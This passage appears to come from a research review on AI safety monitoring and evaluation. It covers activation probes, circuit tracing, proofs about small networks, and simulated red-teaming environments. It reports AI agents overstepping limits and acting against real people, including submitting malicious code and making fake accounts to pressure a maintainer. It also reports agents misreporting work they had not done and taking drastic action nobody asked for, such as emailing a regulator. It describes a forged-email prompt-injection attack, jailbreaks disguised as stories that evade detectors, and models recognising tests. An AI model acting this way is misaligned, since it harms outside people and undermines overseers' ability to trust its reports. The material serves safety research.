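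| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Selected design | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 19.67% |

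The second probe also uses a weighted sum at each token, and it missed few of the long attacks. This shows that linear scores could pick out those attacks and that averaging had hidden them. But the second probe also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The selected design passes each token's activations through a small neural network. It then computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and takes the highest result.

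This design isn't linear, but that mattered little to the researchers because they mainly needed a detector that used little compute. Training a similar design on long prompts instead reduced the share of long attacks it missed to 1.34 per cent, but training took 22 times as much compute.

They also combined the probe with a language model. Prompts with low probe scores are let through, those with high scores are flagged, and the language model classifies the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash classifying about 8 per cent of prompts, the combination had a lower overall error than either detector alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on every prompt. The error bars are wide. The overall error also counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so an operator with different priorities might prefer a different design.

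Both detectors missed many attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. The selected probe missed 42.46 per cent of them and Flash missed 20.65 per cent. Google used this research in deploying probes for Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't do much to stop attackers who adapt.

### Probes after a model update

A probe can also fail when the inputs stay the same but the network changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four safety-related properties on two open language models, reading from six layers. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and tested the old probes on the new versions.

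Some updates used *quantization*, which stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. This did little harm to the probes: the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9 per cent of 840 tests, and no probe dropped below 0.70, the minimum Duan considers useful. Other updates used *fine-tuning*, or further training on new examples. The AUROC then fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of tests, depending on the method, and about one probe in seven dropped below 0.70. Probes for personal information had large drops in 57 per cent of all tests, compared with 8 per cent for probes related to refusal.

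A small fall in AUROC can also hide a larger loss in detection. For probes that detect harmful requests, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell by a median of ten percentage points.

In most cases the information was still there but had moved. New probes trained on the updated models regained a median of 98 per cent of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. It repaired all 111 failures Duan tried it on, but the standard was fairly lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. Both models were small, with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, so the repair may not work as well on the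 largest models.

### What a detector needs

Someone who runs a detector could reply that most of these objections are irrelevant to detection. If a probe catches enough attacks and raises few enough false alarms, it doesn't matter whether it responds to intent or vocabulary, or whether the network uses the same information.

*AgentDecept* (2026) gives this reply some support. Its probes detect when AI agents falsify their work, and they scored an AUROC of 0.979 on test cases from Gemini. The probes read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of what Gemini had done, so they could not have used information present only in Gemini's own activations.

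The reply is right about what a detector is for, but it depends on an error rate measured at the threshold and in the setting where the detector will be used. An AUROC doesn't provide that rate. The *AgentDecept* probe caught 56.8 per cent of the falsifications when its threshold was set for 2 per cent false alarms, but 18.9 per cent when it was set for 1 per cent.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predict whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. With a threshold set to allow false alarms in 5 per cent of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. For a similar probe, a threshold meant to allow 10 per cent false alarms produced 18.7 per cent on the test data. The test was small, and the figures might differ for agents that try only once,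 because each case combined ten attempts at the same task.

A false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per task. If a detector has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, a harmless ten-step task has a 40 per cent chance of setting it off. When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even if the false alarm rate is low. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, there would be about 70 false alarms for each attack. This is a good reason to have a language model check the doubtful cases.

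A measured error rate stays valid only while the inputs and the network remain similar to those in the test. After fine-tuning, someone has to measure it again. Attackers change their inputs on purpose, so an error rate measured on last month's attacks may now be too low.

The reply works best for misuse, because security experts can write and label realistic attacks. It is weaker for deception by the model itself. Jayabahu's successful probe needed labelled examples of the model lying, and developers may have none if nobody has yet caught their model lying. They can test a probe on lies they told the model to tell, but they would have to assume that it works equally well on lies the model tells without being told to.

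## Simplified replacements for a network's computation

A probe reads one quantity from a network and leaves the network unchanged. Some researchers go further and replace part of the network with something simple enough for a person to follow. The modified network is the surrogate, and it produces the same kind of output as the original, so researchers can compare the two on any input.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, made that comparison on inputs unlike those used to build the surrogate. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of nested brackets such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The transformers had to predict each closing bracket, which must match the most recent bracket still open.

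A string's structure is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, whatever their types, so ([]) and {()} have the same structure. The trained networks made no mistakes on new strings with familiar structures and almost none on strings with new structures. They were right about 75 per cent of the time on strings with deeper nesting.

The networks had two layers. The first computed how deeply each bracket was nested, and the second used that depth to find the matching opening bracket. For each position in the string, the second layer computed two lists of 32 numbers, a query and a key. The better an earlier position's key matched the current position's query, the more attention the earlier position got, meaning it had more weight in the prediction.

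Friedman and colleagues simplified this matching step in three ways. The first projected the keys and queries onto the few directions in which they varied most over 1,000 training strings. The second sorted the keys and queries from those strings into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of the nearest cluster. The third, *one-hot attention*, gave all the attention to the best-matching position and didn't depend on any data.

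The simplified network, with keys and queries projected onto only four dimensions, matched the original's predictions nearly 100 per cent of the time on familiar structures. On new structures it often differed from the original, which was still almost always right. A surrogate made by clustering had the same weakness. Someone who studied either surrogate would have underestimated what the network had learned.

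One-hot attention matched the original model well on new structures but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. In some deeply nested strings, the original gave the right bracket the most attention but also gave too much to others, and one-hot attention removed the excess. Because the surrogate then succeeds in cases where the real system fails, this is the worse kind of error for safety.

### Why the error can go either way

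Suppose each key has two coordinates. On the training strings, the first ranges from −10 to 10 and the second only from −0.1 to 0.1. Projecting the keys onto the first coordinate drops the second and still keeps 99.99 per cent of the variation. If the network needs the second coordinate to tell depth 11 from depth 13, the projection works on the training strings and fails on deeper ones.

Something similar seems to have happened with the brackets. The keys and queries strongly encoded whether a depth was odd or even, and the simplified networks kept that but lost some of the finer detail. Even with eight dimensions, the projected network did poorly on cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

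Fitting the projection to a wider range of strings might help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can matter for new inputs even if it accounts for little of the variation in data that include it. The share of variation a surrogate captures is therefore a poor measure of its fidelity.

One-hot attention failed for a different reason. It treats attention as all or nothing, which was accurate enough except on deep nesting. A surrogate does worse than the original network when the simplification removes detail the network relies on, and better when it removes noise that was causing mistakes.

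Friedman and colleagues also tested larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep, then simplified them by projecting the keys and queries of one attention head at a time. Among characters that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified network agreed with it more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference to how often they agreed, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

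Agreement fell by more than the average when the next character belonged to a name that had appeared earlier in the function. In those cases, simplifying a single head reduced agreement to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on other languages. That head appears to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. These networks were small, and simplifying several parts at once could cause larger differences.

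### Replacement models and their error terms

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced a much larger share of the computation in two language models, an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older commercial model. Besides attention, a transformer has components called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. The team trained a substitute for all of a model's MLPs, made of millions of *features*. Only about a hundred are active on a typical token, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or a tendency to name a sport next.

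If y^ℓ is the output of the MLP at layer ℓ, the features' reconstruction of it is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where a^ℓ′ holds the activities of the features at layer ℓ′ and W^{ℓ′→ℓ} holds the weights with which they contribute to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared difference between the two, summed over layers, plus a penalty for having many active features.

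When the features replaced the MLPs, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent, but errors build up because each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it.

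Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They hold the attention patterns at their original values and add an *error term*, y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ, to each reconstruction. If an MLP outputs 10 and the features account for 8, the error term is 2. The corrected model's output matches the original exactly, but this doesn't show that the features explain anything, because features that accounted for 0 would have an error term of 10 and the output would still match.

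The error terms represent everything the features missed in the MLPs' computation on that prompt. Researchers draw the influences between features as an *attribution graph*. An error term in this graph affects other nodes but has no inputs of its own, so anyone tracing the cause of an answer cannot trace back past it.

Two scores measure how much of the computation depends on error terms. *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error terms, with important nodes counting for more. The *replacement score* is stricter and measures how much of the influence on the answer can be traced back to the words of the prompt. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so about two fifths of the influence on the answer began in error terms. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building such graphs, reports about 0.95 and 0.8 for two small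 open models.

Error terms sometimes hide nearly all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with jumbled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what led to the refusal. The features probably fitted the prompt badly because it was unlike typical text. This weakness matters for safety because attackers write unusual prompts on purpose.

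Researchers can suppress a feature in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. If it does, they have learned something about the original model, even if the error terms are large. But they can't conclude that nothing else influenced the answer, and safety arguments often need that conclusion. For example, showing that a model refused because it recognised a harmful request doesn't rule out a second influence that would make it comply with a slightly different request.

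Even when the error terms are small, the corrected model may respond differently to a change than the original does. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models. One layer later the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs also hold the attention patterns fixed without explaining them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to features on the text after option B. It didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct, because that step depended on attention.

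Other researchers have since built replacements for more kinds of model. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), an open library, works with language models of up to 14 billion parameters. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs in an image generator and compares the finished images, because small errors can build up over 16 layers and four rounds of refinement. In image classifiers, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing only late layers barely affected accuracy, but replacing every layer reduced it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the same token as the original 98.7 per cent of the time on the study's own prompts. The earlier figure of 50 per cent is much lower, but it comes from prompts selected to exclude easy tokens.

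*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes restructuring a network into simpler parts without changing what it computes. An exact restructuring would need no error terms, but a large network may not have an exact form that a person could follow.

### When several explanations fit

Suppose a network outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. It might compute "A or B" and "not both" and then combine them, or it might do the same with "A without B" and "B without A". Both explanations give the right output for all four input combinations, so we can't tell from the outputs which is correct. Statisticians call a question *non-identifiable* when the available evidence fits more than one answer.

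*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes. One is underspecification, where the questions asked so far don't separate the candidate explanations, as in this example. The other is overdetermination, where a network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. Removing one may change nothing, because another compensates. The paper recommends addressing underspecification with a narrower class of explanations and overdetermination with more targeted interventions. It also cites Méloux and colleagues, who exhaustively searched toy networks and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

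If the network in the example stores "A or B" somewhere, intervening to change the stored value should change the output predictably. This is the idea behind *causal abstraction*, under which an algorithm counts as a description of a network if matching changes to the algorithm and the network have matching effects.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how easily a network can pass this test. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "Ana and Ben met at the shop. Ben gave a drink to", where the answer is "Ana". The proposed algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other person. The test has four steps:

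1. Choose an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites the network's activations as a new list of numbers. Assume that some of these numbers record which person is the giver.
2. Run the network on the sentence above and on another in which the giver was named first.
3. Copy the chosen numbers from the second run into the first, convert the list back into activations, and let the network finish.
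4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, which now treats Ana as the giver and answers "Ben". Check whether the network also answers "Ben".

Researchers fit the alignment map to make the answers agree on as many pairs as possible, and they usually allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof assumes fairly mild conditions, mainly that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that suitable activations at any layer can produce any output. Roughly, a flexible enough map can recover the sentence from the activations, identify the giver, and produce activations that lead to the required answer. The fit then depends on the map's own computation, so it is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

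The theorem assumes that the network can do the task. But in experiments with flexible maps, the algorithm also matched language models with random weights on 100 per cent of tests, although those models couldn't do the task at all. Linear maps were more informative. For a model with 410 million parameters, their score rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training. Sutter and colleagues don't think this justifies a general preference for linear maps, because some networks may store information in other ways.

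The flexible maps scored badly when the test sentences used names that weren't in the data used to fit the maps. A high score is therefore weak evidence unless the researchers have limited the map or tested it on inputs that differ from those used to fit it.

### Explanations that guide a proof

A wrong explanation could lead to a wrong conclusion about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) avoid this by using the explanation only to shorten a proof about the full network. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running one of these networks on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences proves its exact accuracy, but this would be impossible for most networks.

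The proposed explanation is that the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, then copies the number that gets the most attention. If this is right, the order of the numbers hardly matters, and a proof can treat many small numbers together.

The proof consists of a program C, which computes a figure from the network's weights, and a theorem that for every network M of this design,

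$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy of } M$$

The theorem also covers networks that the explanation describes badly. The program uses the worst possible case for anything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation gives a low bound but never one that is too high. Researchers call a bound near zero *vacuous* because it is true but almost uninformative.

| Method of proof | Calculations (approximate) | Accuracy proved (average) |
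|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simple sequences | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, with separate worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method relies on the fact that one of these networks is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, each with at most three different values. This method makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The full explanation makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the bound by another 25 points.

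The last row shows how much a proof's bound depends on the way it combines worst cases. Suppose two terms depend on the same number. For some values they are 0 and 10, and for others they are 10 and 0, so their sum is always 10. A proof that adds the lowest value of each term gets 0. If it first moves the second term's average for each number into the first term, it gets 10. Gross and colleagues used this trick in the third method but not in the fourth.

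They also found that, for the same kind of proof, bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. The bound can therefore serve as a score for the explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used it to compare explanations of networks that combine permutations (reorderings of a set of objects). Two earlier papers had explained these networks differently, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound from either explanation. Using their own, they proved at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, three times faster than by running every input. The other networks may be just as accurate, since a weak bound could simply mean that the explanation fits them badly.

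Compact proofs don't make explanations identifiable. Two incompatible explanations could both lead to good bounds, but both bounds would be true.

### Errors with no known structure

The main obstacle is that a proof has to allow for errors combining in the worst possible way. For example, if a hundred errors are each +1 or −1, with random and independent signs, their total is typically about 10 in size. But without a proof that some of them cancel, the bound has to be 100.

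Gross and colleagues approximated a network's attention scores, which depend on a product of several matrices. A simple approximation to the whole product had only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately would have saved work, but the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound on the network's accuracy vacuous. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors from separate approximations cancel. They suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst one, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

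These proofs also had to be written by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct one automatically from a *crosscoder*, a set of features that reconstructs the activations of many layers at once. If ε_ℓ bounds the error at layer ℓ, then

$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\, \varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \tau_\ell$$

where K_ℓ limits how much the layer can magnify an existing error and τ_ℓ bounds the new error it adds. If K is 2 and τ is 0.1 at every layer, an error that starts at zero could exceed 100 after ten layers. With current crosscoders the bounds for whole models are vacuous, though those for single MLP layers are not.

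Part of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for such interactions. In the middle layer of a small story-writing model, they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron. This preserved 63 per cent of the performance the full set of features achieved, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty. With a penalty five times as strong, the full set recovered only about half as much of the model's performance as it had with no penalty.

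## Simulated environments in red-teaming

Proofs like those of Gross and colleagues cover only very small networks, so developers usually have to run a large AI agent to find out how it will behave. *Red-teaming* means attacking a system, or tempting it to misbehave, to learn how it fails. For example, testers might hide a malicious instruction in an email that the agent will read.

Red-teamers rarely test agents on real bank accounts. If an agent steals from a simulated bank, nobody loses money, and the testers can check the balances and then reset the bank for the next run. To find out how well the results carry over to real use, they have to run some of the same tests under real conditions, as engineers have done with a self-driving car.

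### Replaying simulated tests on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detailed simulation of a test track in California and ran a car's driving software in it. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and walks on. The tests varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car ever came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. (The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre.)

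About 2 per cent of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers chose seven tests to repeat on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, with settings close to those of failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, with settings far from those of failures | 2 | 5 | 0 |

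Of the 8 runs of failing tests, 5 were unsafe in reality, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of tests that had passed, 14 (93.3 per cent) were safe. Because there were so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 24 to 91 per cent for 5 out of 8 and about 68 to almost 100 per cent for 14 out of 15. Even so, the first interval is too narrow for a claim about failing tests in general, because the eight runs repeated just two tests.

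The simulation was still useful for choosing which tests to run on the track. Setting up the track took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day. If 2 per cent of tests also failed on the track, eight runs of randomly chosen tests would have had an 85 per cent chance of finding no failures.

A simulated pass was weaker evidence. In the one test that passed in simulation but was unsafe on the track, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres in reality. This test was the second safest of the seven by simulated distance. If the simulator can overstate the distance by 3.9 metres, then by the reasoning used for Girard and Pappas's δ, a simulated car would have to stay more than 6.4 metres away to rule out an unsafe real run, which it did in none of the seven tests.

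Some of the difference came from the track equipment. For example, a person started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues therefore measured how the dummy had moved in four runs and simulated those movements five times each. The largest gap between the real and simulated paths was still 5 to 11 on a scale that counts a metre and a second equally. The repeated simulations differed by 1 to 4 on the same scale, because the driving software or its connection to the simulator didn't behave identically each time. The researchers concluded that the simulator wasn't yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

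The same test could also fail for different reasons. In the run with the collision, the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the next run of that test, it detected the dummy but kept switching between giving way and overtaking. Fixing only the detection problem would still leave the car unsafe.

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared the failures of a physical 1:16-scale lane-following car with those of a simulated version. Corrupted camera images caused more frequent and more serious failures in the physical car, while images altered to fool the car's neural network caused more failures in simulation. A tester who relied on the simulator would have underestimated the danger from corrupted images and overestimated the danger from deliberately altered ones.

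### Three kinds of environment for AI agents

The simplest environments for AI agents are abstract games. In a typical network-defense game, the defender sees one bit for each computer, which shows whether the monitoring system has detected a break-in there. The defender chooses from a short list of actions, such as scanning or restoring a computer. It might lose two points when an attacker takes over a computer and one point for restoring it.

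*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates et al., 2026) reports what 25 specialists thought simulated cyber-defence games leave out. The players usually take turns, whereas real attackers, defenders and users act at once. The attacker often follows a fixed strategy. If the game has no ordinary users, a defender can do well with a strategy that would disrupt everyone's work. Some games tell the defender exactly which computers an attacker controls, which no real monitoring tool could do reliably. The games also tend to restart after a fixed number of steps, while a real intruder may enter a network months or years before attacking.

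Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, note that cyber environments have no accepted quantitative measure of fidelity. They also warn that an agent's score often depends on the simulator's assumptions, which makes it hard to compare agents trained in different simulators.

A second kind of environment emulates the software the agent would use. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 50 working imitations of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. In one test, an attacker plants a forged email thread that seems to show the user approving a request. The agent reads it, looks up confidential customer data and sends it to the attacker. Testers can return the system to any saved state and replay the same sequence of events.

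An emulated system also lets evaluators score an agent by what it did rather than what it wrote. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with two common toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request. Someone reading only the final message would count this as a success for the agent, but a program that checks the account would detect that the money is gone. Chen and colleagues expect their results to carry over to the real services because the interfaces match. Matching interfaces remove one source of difference, but the emulated accounts still contain invented people and messages.

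In the third kind, a language model makes up the environment as the test proceeds. The best-known example is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A model called the auditor receives a short instruction about what to test, such as how the model being tested, called the target, responds to pressure to sabotage a competitor. The auditor writes the target's instructions and the user's messages. If the target uses a tool to list the files in a folder, the auditor invents the list. Afterwards, another model reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

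Testers can create a new scenario in a few sentences, without programming. But the auditor has to make up anything the scenario contains, such as a folder, and keep these inventions consistent. Chen and colleagues call Petri's environments highly simplified.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose one definition of the gap for all such environments. They use

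$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

where π is the agent, ψ_s is its score on some measure in simulation, and ψ_r is its score on the same measure in reality. They trace the gap to four possible sources: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds, and what counts as success. As an example of the first, they cite a study in which GPT-5 made errors in 13.5 per cent of its tool calls when users wrote in English and 28.5 per cent when they wrote in Chinese. If the test is in English, the users write in Chinese and the measure is the share of correct calls, G is 15 percentage points.

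G compares overall scores, so it can be zero even if the simulation is wrong about individual cases. If two of ten tests fail in simulation and a different two fail in reality, G is zero, even though both failures that testers found in simulation are false alarms.

### When the model can recognise the test

Unlike the self-driving car, a language model might behave more carefully in a simulator, because it can use clues in the text to work out that it is being tested. This ability is called *evaluation awareness*. The gap between the model's behavior in testing and in real use therefore depends on how realistic the test is, since a less realistic test gives the model more clues.

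A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a model does something harmful at a rate r_test when it treats the situation as a test and at a rate r_real when it treats it as real. Let a be the share of test runs that it treats as tests, and let b be the share of real situations that it mistakes for tests. The rate of harmful behaviour is then

$$a\,r_{\text{test}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{real}} \ \text{ in testing, and } \ b\,r_{\text{test}} + (1-b)\,r_{\text{real}} \ \text{ in use.}$$

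The second rate minus the first is

$$(a-b)(r_{\text{real}} - r_{\text{test}})$$

If the model recognises 90 per cent of tests, never mistakes a real situation for one, and misbehaves in 10 per cent of situations it treats as real but never in tests, testers will measure a rate of 1 per cent. More runs of the same test would only give them a more precise estimate of that 1 per cent. (The calculation is a simplification, because suspicion comes in degrees and real situations also differ from tests in other ways.)

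The difference disappears if either factor is zero. Testers can try to reduce the first factor by making tests more realistic, and developers can try to reduce the second by training a model to behave the same way whatever it suspects. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this property *evaluation invariance*.

In the post, cheema complains that developers report models' awareness of being tested without reporting its effect on behaviour. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, it examined the model's internal activity for signs that the model was treating the audit as a test. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the signs were strong enough for the judge to connect them to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But according to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much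 the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader knows something about a but almost nothing about r_real − r_test.

Hiding the test from an agent with tools is hard. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was running. AISI reports that the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

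### Asking the model which transcript is real

The obvious way to measure awareness is to count how often a model states that it suspects a test, but a model may have suspicions that it doesn't state. Ahlqvist and colleagues, whose study appeared in September 2026, therefore also measure *realism win rate*:

1. Take the transcript of a finished Petri audit and the transcript of a real conversation.
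2. Show both to another copy of the target model and ask which is more realistic.
3. Repeat this with many pairs. The realism win rate is the share in which the model picks the audit.

If the model could not tell the real conversation from the test, the rate would be 50 per cent. A rate of 10 per cent means that it picks the real one nine times out of ten. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat stated suspicion as a lower bound on awareness and this measure as closer to an upper bound. A model that can spot a test when asked to compare two transcripts might not have thought about the question during the test.

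They tried to raise the rate by giving the auditor more chances to revise. Before each step of the audit, the auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result. In each of two rounds, a copy of the target model criticises every draft for anything that looks like a test, and the auditor rewrites it. Copies of the target then compare the versions in pairs until one wins. The last column of the table shows the effect on the judges' score for concerning behaviour by the target.

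| Target model | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | Realism win rate, with revision | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |

The method helped with every model, but the audits remained easy to recognise. GPT-5.5 still picked the real conversation 94 per cent of the time.

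Ahlqvist and colleagues found that three of the models behaved worse in the revised audits because those audits tested different things, not because the models were less likely to notice the test. The revised audits were longer and more gradual, and their harmful requests were less blatant. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse openly harmful requests in ordinary audits, but it often went along when the revised audits placed the same kind of harm inside routine work, even after it had flagged the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often reported doing things it hadn't done, and the longer tasks gave it more opportunities to do so.

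GPT-5.5's score fell for a similar reason. Much of its concerning behaviour in ordinary audits was drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It acted this way when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human it could contact. The revised audits never produced that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead.

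The study is good evidence that unrealistic scenarios give a misleading picture of how a model behaves, and that the error can go in either direction. It is weak evidence about whether these models behave better when they suspect a test, because the content of the audits and the number of clues changed together. Ahlqvist and colleagues say current models rarely appear to game evaluations. They also mention Gram, a similar auditing tool for Gemini agents, whose developers found that more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing.

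An auditor that tries to be realistic tends to drift away from what it was supposed to test. After the revisions, GPT-5.5's audits fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a 0-to-1 scale of how well they followed their instructions. The improvement in realism remained among the audits that had stayed on topic.

One weakness of the win rate is that a model can often tell audits from real conversations by subject alone, because real conversations are mostly mundane and audits usually contain a chance to do something terrible. To remove that clue, Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits with the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions and compared each result with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, no single method reached a win rate of 20 per cent. A model can therefore still recognise the simulated environment when the task is ordinary.

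The rate also depends on how perceptive the model is. In a separate experiment, the small model Haiku 4.5 picked the ordinary audit over the real conversation 66 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 per cent for Opus 4.7. An environment that is realistic enough for one model may therefore be obviously artificial to its successor. Copies of the target criticise the drafts, choose between them and judge the result, so the method could remove only the clues those copies mention. A model could use this role to weaken its own test, although the researchers saw no sign of that.

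For coding agents, they also tried running the target inside the real software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code, while the auditor continued to invent the results of the target's actions. This raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9 to 21 per cent and GPT-5.5's from 0.1 to 3 per cent. Adding revision raised GPT-5.5's win rate to 9 per cent. Revision also made the models state their suspicions less often, but using the real software did not.

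### When a model takes real people for simulated ones

Connecting a simulated environment to the outside world can make it more realistic, but the environment then no longer confines the harm. In July 2026, AISI was testing whether AI agents could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had access to the real internet because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* adds that the institute had turned off some safety filters to see what the models were capable of.

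Some agents used the internet to act against real people and organisations. The software developer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical report, which counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two challenges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such action in 9 of Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, that model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

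This is the case in the calculation above where b is greater than zero, because a model can treat a real situation as a test. If Mythos 5 attacked only when it believed its victims were simulated, r_test would be higher than r_real, and tests would make it look more dangerous than it is.

In October 2026, AISI's own researchers rebuilt the incident in simulation to investigate it (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model frequently reasoned, as it had in the original incident, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. This was true in the simulation, so the researchers examined the reasons the model gave and found them invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results for models from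 other companies.

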